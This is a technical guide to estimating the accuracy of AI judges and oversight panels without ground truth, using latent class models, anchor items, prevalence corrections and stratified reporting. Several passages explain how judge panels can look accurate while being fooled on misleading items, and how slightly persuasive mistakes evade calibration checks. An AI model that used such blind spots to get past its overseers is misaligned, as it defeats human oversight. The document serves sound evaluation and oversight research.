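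The standard test and the bootstrap can lead to opposite conclusions. Koukounari and colleagues analyzed five test results for each of 258 children in Uganda, where the parasitic worm infection schistosomiasis is common. Only 17 of the 32 possible patterns of results occurred. The standard test would reject the constant-error model, with a p-value of about 0.01, but the bootstrap p-value was 0.125.

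The bootstrap also did not reject a finite mixture model, in which every test is always right about some people (p = 0.060). Under this model, the estimated specificity of a urine test was 88%, compared with 80% under the constant-error model, and the estimated sensitivity of stool microscopy was about 73% instead of 79%. A researcher who fitted only one of these models and saw it pass would not have known about the other estimates.

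### Four accounts of the same votes

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that this is a general problem. If the analyst assumes the wrong form of dependence between tests, the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased. With few tests, likelihood comparisons and other diagnostics may not reveal which form is right.

The four-judge example shows why. If half the answers are correct within each kind of item, the frequencies of the vote patterns from four similar judges depend only on the averages of $J^2$ and $J^4$ over the items. All four accounts in this table have an average $J^2$ of 0.45 and an average $J^4$ of 0.332, so they predict the same frequency for every vote pattern.

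| Items | Judges' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half easy (95% accuracy), half hard (65%) | 80% |
| 30% that every judge gets right, 70% with 73% accuracy | 81% |
| 61% with 93% accuracy, 39% on which judges guess | 76% |
| Half easy (95%), half misleading (35%) | 65% |

The second row is a finite mixture model, which calculates accuracy as $0.30+0.70\times0.731$. It would fit the votes from the easy-and-hard panel perfectly but overestimate accuracy by about one percentage point. The account with guessing would underestimate accuracy by four points.

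A fifth similar judge wouldn't help distinguish these accounts, and a sixth would barely help. Six judges would split three against three on 11.9% of items if the first row were true and on 10.6% if the second were. It takes about 2,600 items for that gap to exceed two standard errors. No number of similar judges could distinguish the first row from the last.

### When a failing panel looks like a good one

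The first and last rows differ only in whether judges are right on 65% or 35% of the harder items. Votes alone aren't enough to tell which is true, even when the base rate isn't 50%. For example, a stratum of 200 misleading items with a base rate of 40% has 80 correct answers and 120 wrong ones. If judges are right on 35% of these items, a judge accepts, on average, 28 of the correct answers and 78 of the wrong ones.

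In a second stratum of 200 items, judges are right 65% of the time and the base rate is 60%. On average, a judge accepts 78 of the 120 correct answers and 28 of the 80 wrong ones. Both strata contain 120 answers that each judge accepts with probability 65% and 80 that each judge accepts with probability 35%. If the judges' errors are independent within each stratum, each pattern of votes has the same probability in both, however many judges there are.

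This is the reversal problem, and it is serious for oversight because a latent class model can make the panel look accurate on exactly the questions where it is being fooled. Under the model, 74% of the answers a judge accepts would appear to be correct, when the true figure is 26%. The model would also overstate how often the supervised AI system is right.

Analysts usually rule out the reversed solution by assumption. Keddie and colleagues required each test's sensitivity to exceed one minus its specificity, so Youden's J had to be positive. This constraint is reasonable for a laboratory test, but it rules out the correct solution in a stratum of misleading items, where J is negative.

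A trustworthy expert vote can resolve the ambiguity. If the expert is right on 80% of these misleading items and the judges on 35%, with independent errors, a judge agrees with the expert only 41% of the time. The agreement rate would be the same if the judges were right on 65% and the expert on 20%. Anyone confident that the expert does better than chance on these items can reject that alternative, but the confidence must come from something other than the votes.

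It takes few anchor items to tell whether a judge's accuracy is 35% or 65%. Each right verdict multiplies the odds in favour of 65% by 65/35, and each wrong verdict divides them by the same factor. A judge that is right 65% of the time typically scores 13 out of 20, which gives odds of about 41 to 1. With 30 anchor items, the typical odds are about 260 to 1.

### Choosing the anchor items

Measuring accuracy takes more anchors than finding out which side of 50% it is on. A workable design has five steps:

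1. Draw items at random within each difficulty stratum, taking more from the hard strata.
2. Establish their true answers without consulting the judges' votes or the labels being scored.
3. Mix the anchors with the other items, so that judges can't tell which ones they are.
4. Fit the latent class model to all the items, with the anchors' answers fixed.
5. Compare the model's estimates with each judge's accuracy on the anchors alone.

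Most anchors should be hard items, where expert labels are probably worst, reversal is most likely, and the votes give the least precise estimates. Accuracy estimates from known answers are also noisier on hard items, since a judge's verdicts vary most when accuracy is near 50%. About 70 of every 100 anchors should be hard items if the goal is the most precise estimate of average accuracy over equal numbers of easy and hard items. A few easy anchors are still needed to check that the easy stratum is easy.

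Random selection matters because items whose answers are easy to verify may also be easy to judge. Suppose a researcher draws 100 hard items but can verify the answers to only 60. If the judge is right on 70% of those 60 and on 50% of the other 40, the anchors will give an estimated accuracy of 70%, but its accuracy on all 100 is 62%. The researcher should keep working on the unverified items or report how many there were.

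When no proof or test can settle a question, the best available answer may come from several specialists who have no time limit and can consult the full source. Zhang, Chen and Albert (2012) also used a group of experts to estimate raters' accuracy in *Estimating diagnostic accuracy of raters without a gold standard*. Specialists can make the same mistakes, so their consensus is weaker evidence than a proof or a test. If real doubt remains, treating the consensus as another highly accurate judge is safer than treating it as a known answer.

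### Putting known answers into the likelihood

For each item, the constant-error model adds two probabilities. One, $A$, is the probability that the answer is correct and the judges vote as they did, and it includes the base rate π as a factor. The other, $B$, is the corresponding probability for a wrong answer, with 1 − π as a factor. On an anchor item we know which of the two applies, so only that one enters the log-likelihood:

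$$\sum_{\text{unknown}}\log\big(A+B\big)+\sum_{\text{known correct}}\log A+\sum_{\text{known wrong}}\log B$$

In Dawid and Skene's procedure, the researcher fixes the chance that an anchor's answer is correct at 1 or 0. A researcher who chose how many anchors would have correct answers should leave π and 1 − π out of the anchor terms, because that choice gives no information about the base rate. The same change works for a latent trait model, with $A$ and $B$ averaged over the unobserved trait. With difficulty strata, each stratum has its own $A$ and $B$.

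Adding anchors isn't enough to correct a bad model, because the other items can outweigh them. In the running example, with 1,600 items and three judges assumed to be alike, the constant-error model estimates accuracy at 83.5%, when the true figure is 80%. Giving the model the true answers to 100 randomly chosen items would lower its estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The last step of the design therefore compares the model with the anchors alone.

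The anchors can also test how reliable the unanimous verdicts are. On 100 hard anchor items, the three judges would be unanimous about 32 times and wrong on about four of those. Under the constant-error model, unanimous verdicts have an error rate of 0.8%, so the chance of two or more errors among 32 would be about 3%. The actual chance is about 94%. Testing against 100 known answers would therefore very probably reveal this fault in the model, which can't be detected from the three judges' votes alone.

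Albert and Dodd's follow-up study covered cases with a gold standard for part of the sample. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, even a small percentage of known results made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Koukounari and colleagues note that the simulations gave six tests the same sensitivity and specificity, which is simpler than most real panels.

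Their own simulations, with five unequal tests, were less encouraging for small samples. They generated data with a shared trait for 250 people, 8% of whom were infected. Without any known results, the average error in the estimated sensitivities ranged from −40 to +20 percentage points. Verifying a random 20% of people greatly improved the estimates, but the constant-error model's sensitivity estimates could still be off by up to 10 points.

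A fifth of 250 people is 50, and at a base rate of 8% only about four of them would be infected, which is too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Precision depends on the number of anchors of each kind, so a study of judges should set a minimum number of correct and wrong anchor answers in each hard stratum instead of a percentage of the whole test set.

### What 100 anchors buy

If a judge is right on 65% of 100 hard anchor items, the 95% interval for its accuracy on such items extends about 9 percentage points either way. This estimate requires no latent class model and no assumption about how judges' errors are related. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, with 50 anchors for each, widens the intervals to about 13 points either way. Halving any of these widths takes four times as many anchors.

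Without known answers, getting an interval as narrow took 200 hard items and three judges known to be exactly alike, for a total of 600 verdicts. With known answers, scoring one judge takes 100 verdicts and 100 verified answers, which is cheaper if verifying an answer costs less than five verdicts. Verification may well cost more when difficult questions require expert time, but the design without known answers would still depend on an assumption about the judges that is rarely credible.

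Latent class models are more useful when a study already has many votes on items whose answers would be expensive to verify. The models can then estimate the probability that each answer is correct and extend the analysis to strata with few anchors. But the anchors alone may be enough to estimate a single judge's accuracy on hard questions.

### Is the item hard, or is the label wrong?

When most judges reject an expert's label, the label may be wrong, or most judges may be mistaken about that item. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tried to tell these cases apart using 114 language models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, including JudgeBench and RewardBench, test models that act as judges.

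Their method relies on how agreement with the label changes as models get stronger. If an item is hard and its label is right, stronger models should choose the labelled answer more often. If the label is wrong, they should choose it less often. Land and Bikel use a two-parameter item-response model with an added floor $c_i$ and ceiling $d_i$:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ matches the label on item } i)=c_i+(d_i-c_i)\,\sigma\big(\lambda_i(\alpha_j-\delta_i)\big)$$

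The ceiling is the probability that an extremely strong model would match the label. The method first estimates each model's ability from items on which better models tend to do better. It then fits every item twice, with the ceiling fixed once at 1 and once at 0, and flags the item if the zero ceiling fits better.

GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 items with the strongest evidence against the label were mislabelled, excluding items classed as matters of taste. The figure was 91.5% when items were ranked by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label, and 81.5% with GLAD. GPT-5.4 made each judgement after reading other models' arguments for both answers. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but it could still share mistakes with the other strong models.

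The audit is also relevant to the worry that labels get worse as questions get harder. In the chat section of RM-Bench, a benchmark for models that score responses, the method flagged 15% of easy items, 13% of normal ones and 32% of hard ones. A frequent fault in RM-Bench was that the response labeled better was very terse, while the one labeled worse was detailed but contained a planted error. A judge could reasonably prefer the detailed response, so part of any drop in accuracy on the hard items may come from the labels.

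Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on these preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. The labels may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Either way, its errors coincide with errors in the labels, which raises its measured accuracy.

The method can fail on misleading items. It flagged 6 of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, whose labels Land and Bikel treated as correct because experts wrote the questions and people without that expertise can't reliably check the answers. On these six items, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. Some of the six labels may be wrong, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that the responses can't distinguish misleading items from mislabelled ones. They recommend using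 the flags to decide which items to review, without changing any labels automatically. On a misleading item, automatic relabelling would mark the stronger models' wrong answer as correct.

The method also needs many models of varied ability. Precision among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. A study with three to five judges can't use its own votes this way, but it could have a large set of other models answer the questions and send the flagged items to experts. The rechecked items should stay separate from the randomly drawn anchors, because items selected for disagreement are harder than average.

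### Checks to run before reporting an estimate

A 2014 review, *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard*, found that readers often couldn't judge whether published results were valid because the studies included too little information about model fit and too little outside evidence. The checks below provide both. Several are posterior predictive checks, in which the researcher simulates votes from the fitted model, allowing for uncertainty in its estimates, and compares them with the real votes.

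The result of such a check depends on the cut-off. For each pair of tests, Koukounari and colleagues added up the misfit over the four combinations of results and treated a total above 16 as a sign of a problem, so one pair in the Ugandan data passed with a total of 10.4. But the constant-error model reproduces almost exactly how often each test is positive, so the misfit in one combination determines the misfit in the other three. The total therefore amounts to roughly a single comparison, for which the usual cut-off is about 4, and the pair fails by that standard.

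Priors also need checking, because one that looks neutral can carry strong assumptions. Cerullo and colleagues examined a supposedly vague prior for the latent trait model, in which each $b_j$ is uniform between 0 and 5. This prior implies a median correlation of 0.78 between tests before any data are observed. In their simulations with 300 patients and independent tests, changing the prior moved the multivariate probit model's combined error in sensitivity and specificity from 8.7 to 14.0 points. The priors that allowed only positive correlations did worst.

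| Check | What to do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Even splits | Simulate votes from the fitted model and count items on which the panel divides evenly | The real panel divides evenly more often than in nearly all simulations |
| Pairs of judges | Compare real and simulated agreement for every pair, in each stratum | A pair agrees much more or less than predicted, or a judge agrees with the expert less often than chance |
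| Hidden votes | Hide a random 10% of votes, refit the model and predict them | Predictions are no better than each item's average vote, or much worse in hard strata |
| Reversal | Refit without requiring judges to beat chance, starting from reversed error rates | Two solutions fit equally well and the anchors can't decide, or they favour accuracy below 50% |
| Anchor items | Predict their answers from the votes alone | Confident predictions are wrong more often than their stated probabilities allow |
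| Rival models | Fit constant-error, latent trait, finite mixture and multivariate probit models where there are enough judges | Models fit about equally well but give accuracies far enough apart to change the decision |
| Priors | Simulate from the priors alone, then refit with other reasonable priors | The priors already imply strong correlations or high accuracy, or the estimates move substantially |

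## Reporting a score for the questions the judge will face

An anchor set of 30 easy items and 70 hard ones is good for measuring a judge's accuracy within each stratum, but the judge's average accuracy across the set applies only to that mix. A judge that is right on 95% of easy items and 65% of hard ones would average 74%. The questions it will actually face might be mostly easy or mostly hard, and the reported score should reflect their mix.

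### Weighting the strata to match the target

Epidemiologists compare death rates in towns with different age structures by applying each town's rate at every age to one common population. They call this standardisation, and the same method works for judges. The target is the set of questions for which the score should hold. If $a_s$ is the judge's accuracy in stratum $s$ and $w_s$ is the share of target items in that stratum, then

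$$\text{accuracy on the target}=\sum_s w_s\,a_s$$

If 80% of the target questions are easy, the judge scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65%, or 89%. If 20% are easy, it scores 71%.

To find the weights, a researcher can draw a random sample of the questions the judge will face and grade their difficulty with the measure that defined the strata. This doesn't require knowing the answers. Small errors in the weights change the score only slightly. If the researcher overestimates the easy share by 10 points, this judge's score rises by 3 points, a tenth of the gap between the strata.

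The interval around the score depends on the target too. With $n_s$ test items in each stratum, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_s w_s^2\,\frac{a_s(1-a_s)}{n_s}}$$

With 100 test items in each stratum, the 95% interval is about 4 points either way for the mostly easy target and 7.5 points for the mostly hard one.

Each stratum's weight is its share of the correct answers for sensitivity and its share of the wrong answers for specificity. In the earlier example, with base rates of 90% on easy items and 40% on hard ones, an even mix gave a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 69%. If only 20% of the items are easy, sensitivity falls to 76% and specificity to 66%.

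Standardisation assumes that accuracy within a stratum is the same in the test set and the target. The strata therefore have to divide the questions by every factor that strongly affects the judge's accuracy and differs between the two sets, including the strength of the arguments.

### A ranking that depends on the test sets

Suppose one team tests oversight protocol A on a set with 30% easy items, and another tests protocol B on a set with 80% easy items.

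| | Easy items | Hard items | Score on its own test set | Score on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol A | 94% | 70% | 77.2% | 82% |
| Protocol B | 96% | 60% | 88.8% | 78% |

B's published score is almost 12 points higher than A's, but on an even mix of easy and hard items A leads by 4 points. On B's own test set, A would have scored 89.2%, slightly higher than B. B is the better protocol only if more than about 83% of the target items are easy.

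*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. It reports results for an automatic scorer that checked whether language models had made unsupported claims about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. The scorer's F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of unsupported claims it catches, was 0.67 on 550 responses chosen to include many difficult ones and 0.92 on 288 responses sampled evenly across models and prompts. Both figures measure agreement with another language model, Mistral Large 3, not with verified answers.

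### From verdicts to the share of correct answers

Often the aim is to use the judge to measure how often the supervised AI system is right. The judge's raw acceptance rate can be far from the system's true accuracy. If 90% of answers are correct and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 71%, it accepts only 66.8% of all answers.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, works backwards from the acceptance rate $p$ to the true share of correct answers:

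$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

With the right error rates, this gives (0.668 + 0.71 − 1)/0.42, or 90%. The researcher has to estimate those rates from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that have both trusted labels and the judge's verdicts.

Suppose the calibration set is 80% easy, so the measured sensitivity and specificity are both 89%, while the target is only 20% easy. The correction then returns

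$$\frac{0.668+0.89-1}{0.89+0.89-1}=71.5\%$$

The true share is still 90%. The result looks plausible, so a developer might conclude that the AI system fails on more than a quarter of its answers when it fails on a tenth. If the researcher instead calibrates on the mostly hard set and applies the rates to the mostly easy one, the estimate is 124%. This mistake is easier to notice because a share can't exceed 100%.

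Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for model judges and show that it remains unbiased when the calibration set and the target have different shares of correct answers. They assume that the judge is as likely to accept a correct answer in one set as in the other, and likewise for an incorrect answer. They argue that this is realistic because researchers use the same judge and prompt for both sets. But a spectrum effect can violate this assumption even when the judge and prompt are unchanged.

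Their experiments don't test this problem. They simulated a shift between the calibration and test sets, but gave the judge the same error rates on every item. Their test on real data used comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI responses is better. They split these comparisons into calibration and test sets at random, so both sets had the same mix.

They acknowledge that features such as response length could break the condition, and they suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as long and short responses, correcting within each group, and then combining the results. The same method works for difficulty. In the example, the judge accepts 86% of the easy answers in the target and 62% of the hard ones, and correcting each figure with its own group's error rates gives 90% in both cases.

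### How many labels the correction needs

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) shows why a judge's error rate should be reported separately for each kind of question. The study tested language models that recommend films, businesses and toys. The models often invented items, so Ravikumar had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each recommended title matched an entry in the relevant catalogue, and compared its verdicts with 201 human labels. The judge was wrong 12% of the time overall, but its error rate was 2.3% for films, 7.5% for businesses and 21.8% for toys.

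However, correcting within each catalogue wasn't a complete solution. On the film catalogue, the correction put the share of invented titles below zero for three of the four recommenders. Ravikumar attributes this to having only three labelled titles that were not in the catalogue. The published counts suggest that a single labelling result also made the correction too large. The judge wrongly rejected one of the 40 labelled films that were in the catalogue, which implies a false rejection rate of 2.5%, but it had rejected only 0.6% to 2.0% of those three recommenders' titles in total.

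Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result and also gave intervals based on the human labels. For toys, the estimated share of invented titles was 51%, with an interval from 42% to 61%. All the labels came from one person, so the intervals don't account for that person's mistakes.

Weak judges also make the correction imprecise, because it divides by Youden's J, which is small for them. Lee and colleagues compare the correction with estimating the share of correct answers from the labelled answers alone. Their formula implies that when half the answers are correct, a judge must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise, even with unlimited verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the corresponding requirement.

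The difference is large for hard items. If the judge is right on 65% of them and half the answers are correct, using 100 labels directly gives an interval of about 10 points either way. Using the same labels to calibrate the judge gives an interval of about 31 points either way.

### When a new system makes different mistakes

Calibrating on exactly the target questions can still give a wrong score when a different AI system answers them. In the earlier example with an even mix of easy and hard questions, the AI system answers 90% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly. The researcher calibrates on that system's answers, then scores a newer system that gets 95% and 70% of the same questions right. The judge is exactly as accurate on each kind of question as before, but the corrected score for the newer system is 77.3%, while its true accuracy is 82.5%. The estimated improvement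 is therefore 12.3 points instead of 17.5.

Correcting within strata fixes this example only because a wrong answer to a hard question is assumed to be equally easy to spot whichever system gave it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's error rates on one system's answers also hold for another's, using questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. One judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.53 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B, mainly because it accepted many of Gemma 3's wrong answers. The interval for the difference was 0.19 to 0.51.

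Gemma 3 was in fact the more accurate model, by 4.8 points. The raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 21.8 points behind, with an interval from 11.7 to 34.1. The correction made the error worse because, with one set of error rates for both models, it reduces to

$$\hat\theta_A-\hat\theta_B=\frac{p_A-p_B}{J}$$

A shared correction therefore cannot reverse a wrong ranking when J is positive, and can only widen the gap. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from −64 to +35 points, too wide to be useful.

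Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values. A large difference is a clear warning against using one correction for both systems, but a small one doesn't show that doing so is safe. On mathematics questions, the judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma 3 was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, yet the shared correction put it 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

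Crayton found a similar distortion when comparing prompts on the same questions. According to the automatic scorer, models made unsupported claims 9.3 points more often when the user expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when the user neutrally asked it to reconsider. According to Mistral Large 3, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Correcting the scorer separately for each prompt might have helped, but when Crayton tried this in another comparison, with 48 labelled responses per prompt, the interval ran from −15 to +20 points.

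### Labels from the target itself

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. The researcher labels a random sample of the target answers and collects the judge's verdicts on all of them. The estimate is the judge's acceptance rate on the target, plus the average amount by which the true labels exceed the verdicts in the labelled sample:

$$\hat\theta=p+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(z_i-v_i)$$

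Here $m$ is the number of labelled answers, $z_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is correct, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge accepts it. On the mostly hard target, the judge accepts 66.8% of answers when 90% are correct. In a random sample from that target, the percentage of correct answers will exceed the percentage accepted by 23.2 points on average, and adding this difference to 66.8% gives 90%. A spectrum effect causes no bias because the sample has, on average, the target's mix of easy and hard items.

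This protection disappears if the labels come from a different set of questions. In the mostly easy set, where 90% of answers are also correct, the judge accepts 81.2%, a shortfall of 8.8 points. Adding those 8.8 points to the 66.8% would give 75.6%, not much better than the 71.5% from the Rogan-Gladen correction.

A refinement called PPI++ lets the researcher give less weight to a poor judge:

$$\hat\theta=\bar z+\lambda\,(p-\bar v)$$

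where $\bar z$ and $\bar v$ are the averages of the labels and verdicts in the labelled sample. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the precision of each method. The table below applies its formulas to 200 labelled answers drawn at random from a target where 90% of answers are correct, with a very large number of additional verdicts. It shows how far the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate, in percentage points.

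| Method | Judge right on 71% | Judge right on 89% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| PPI++ | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 15.0 | 5.6 |

With the weaker judge, PPI++ is barely more precise than using the labels alone. Even with the better judge, the original form of prediction-powered inference is slightly less precise than using the labels alone, because it gives every verdict full weight.

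Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for the Rogan-Gladen correction. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given intervals about as narrow as those of PPI++.

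In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method that put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13.7 points when the true lead was 4.8. With twice as many labels, its interval ran from 8.2 to 18.5 points, which excluded the true lead. So even labels for each system didn't produce a reliable estimate of the gap when the judge was this weak.

Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to handle error rates that vary with difficulty. They suggest using the verdict and the item's features to predict whether each answer is right, then using the labelled sample to correct the average prediction. Difficulty would be a natural feature to include.

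### Checking whether an old calibration still holds

Labelling a new sample for every AI system is expensive, so Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose calibrating once and then checking the calibration on each new system. They fit a curve that predicts the trusted label from the judge's score. For each new system, the researcher collects a few trusted labels and tests whether the average difference between label and prediction is zero. If it isn't, the researcher recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score.

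They tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five versions of an AI system. A calibration from the original version passed the test on three of the others and failed on the fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful. On that version, the labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment shows that the test can detect a change as measured by a stronger model's labels, but not as measured by verified answers.

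A deliberately unhelpful system is also much easier to detect than one that makes slightly more persuasive mistakes. If the differences between label and prediction have a standard deviation of 0.45, which is realistic for right-or-wrong labels, about 17 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 31 points. The same chance of detecting a 5-point shift requires about 640 labels. Passing the test with a few dozen labels therefore rules out only large failures.

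Errors can also cancel in the average. Suppose a researcher calibrates a judge on an even mix of easy and hard items, half of them with correct answers, and finds that 80% of accepted answers and 20% of rejected ones are correct. The judge is then used only on hard items, again with half the answers correct, and accepts half of them. The predicted share of correct answers is 50%, which is right, so the test detects no problem. But only 65% of the accepted answers are correct, and 35% of the rejected ones are. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the differences separately at different levels of the judge's score, which here would mean testing accepted and rejected answers separately. Doing so within each difficulty stratum would locate the problem.

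### Items harder than any with a known answer

Every method so far needs some trusted labels for each kind of item in the target. If part of the target is too difficult for anyone to check the answers, we know the weight for that stratum but not the judge's accuracy on it, so we can't calculate a standardised score for the whole target.

Suppose a target is 70% easy, 20% hard and 10% beyond checking. The first two strata contribute 79.5 points to the judge's score. The last contributes between 0 and 10, so accuracy on the whole target lies between 79.5% and 89.5%, before allowing for sampling error. If we assume the judge is no more accurate on the items beyond checking than on the hard ones, the upper limit falls to 86%. If half the target were beyond checking, the range would be 50 points wide, and more test items in the other strata wouldn't narrow it.

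A researcher could extend the trend from the easier strata, but the result would depend on the model. The judge's accuracy falls from 95% on easy items to 65% on hard ones. If the log odds fall by the same amount with the next step in difficulty, as in the regression model for strata, accuracy drops to 15%. Under GLAD, which doesn't allow a competent judge to do worse than chance, it stays above 50%. Both models fit the checkable items equally well, so a researcher can't use those items to decide whether to trust the judge's verdicts or reverse them.

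### A reporting template

The example below uses invented results for 200 anchor items. In each stratum, half the items have correct answers and half have wrong ones. The target has the same balance in the strata that can be checked. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | Model, version, full prompt and argument format |
| Trusted answers | Two specialists with full sources and no time limit, who did not see the judge's verdicts |
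| Difficulty measure | Share of 20 separate non-experts who answered correctly; easy means at least half |
| Easy stratum | 60 items; sensitivity 97% (83–99), specificity 93% (79–98) |
| Hard stratum | 140 items; sensitivity 70% (58–79), specificity 60% (48–71) |
| Mix in the test set | 30% easy, 70% hard; raw accuracy 74% |
| Mix in the target | 30% easy, 60% hard, 10% beyond checking, from a random sample of 500 expected questions |
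| Standardised accuracy, checkable part | 75% (69–81) |
| Hardest verified stratum | Hard items that the specialists could settle |
| Possible accuracy, whole target | 67.5% to 77.5%, before sampling error |

The scores by stratum matter most, because readers with a different target can use them to calculate their own standardised score. If the strata are based on a continuous measure, the report should give the cut-off and the distribution of difficulty within each stratum, since "hard" could otherwise mean different things in the test set and the target.

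The report should state which sources of uncertainty its intervals include. The intervals in the table cover the sampling of anchor items but not mistakes by the specialists or errors in the target mix. When the strata rely on a latent class model instead of known answers, the report should also give the model's assumptions and the range of estimates from rival models.

A comparison of two judges or protocols should use the same target mix for both and give an interval for the difference. If the ranking depends on the mix, the report should give the mix at which the ranking changes, which is 83% easy items for protocols A and B. If the judge's verdicts are used to compare two AI systems, readers also need J for each system. When J is low or differs between the systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.
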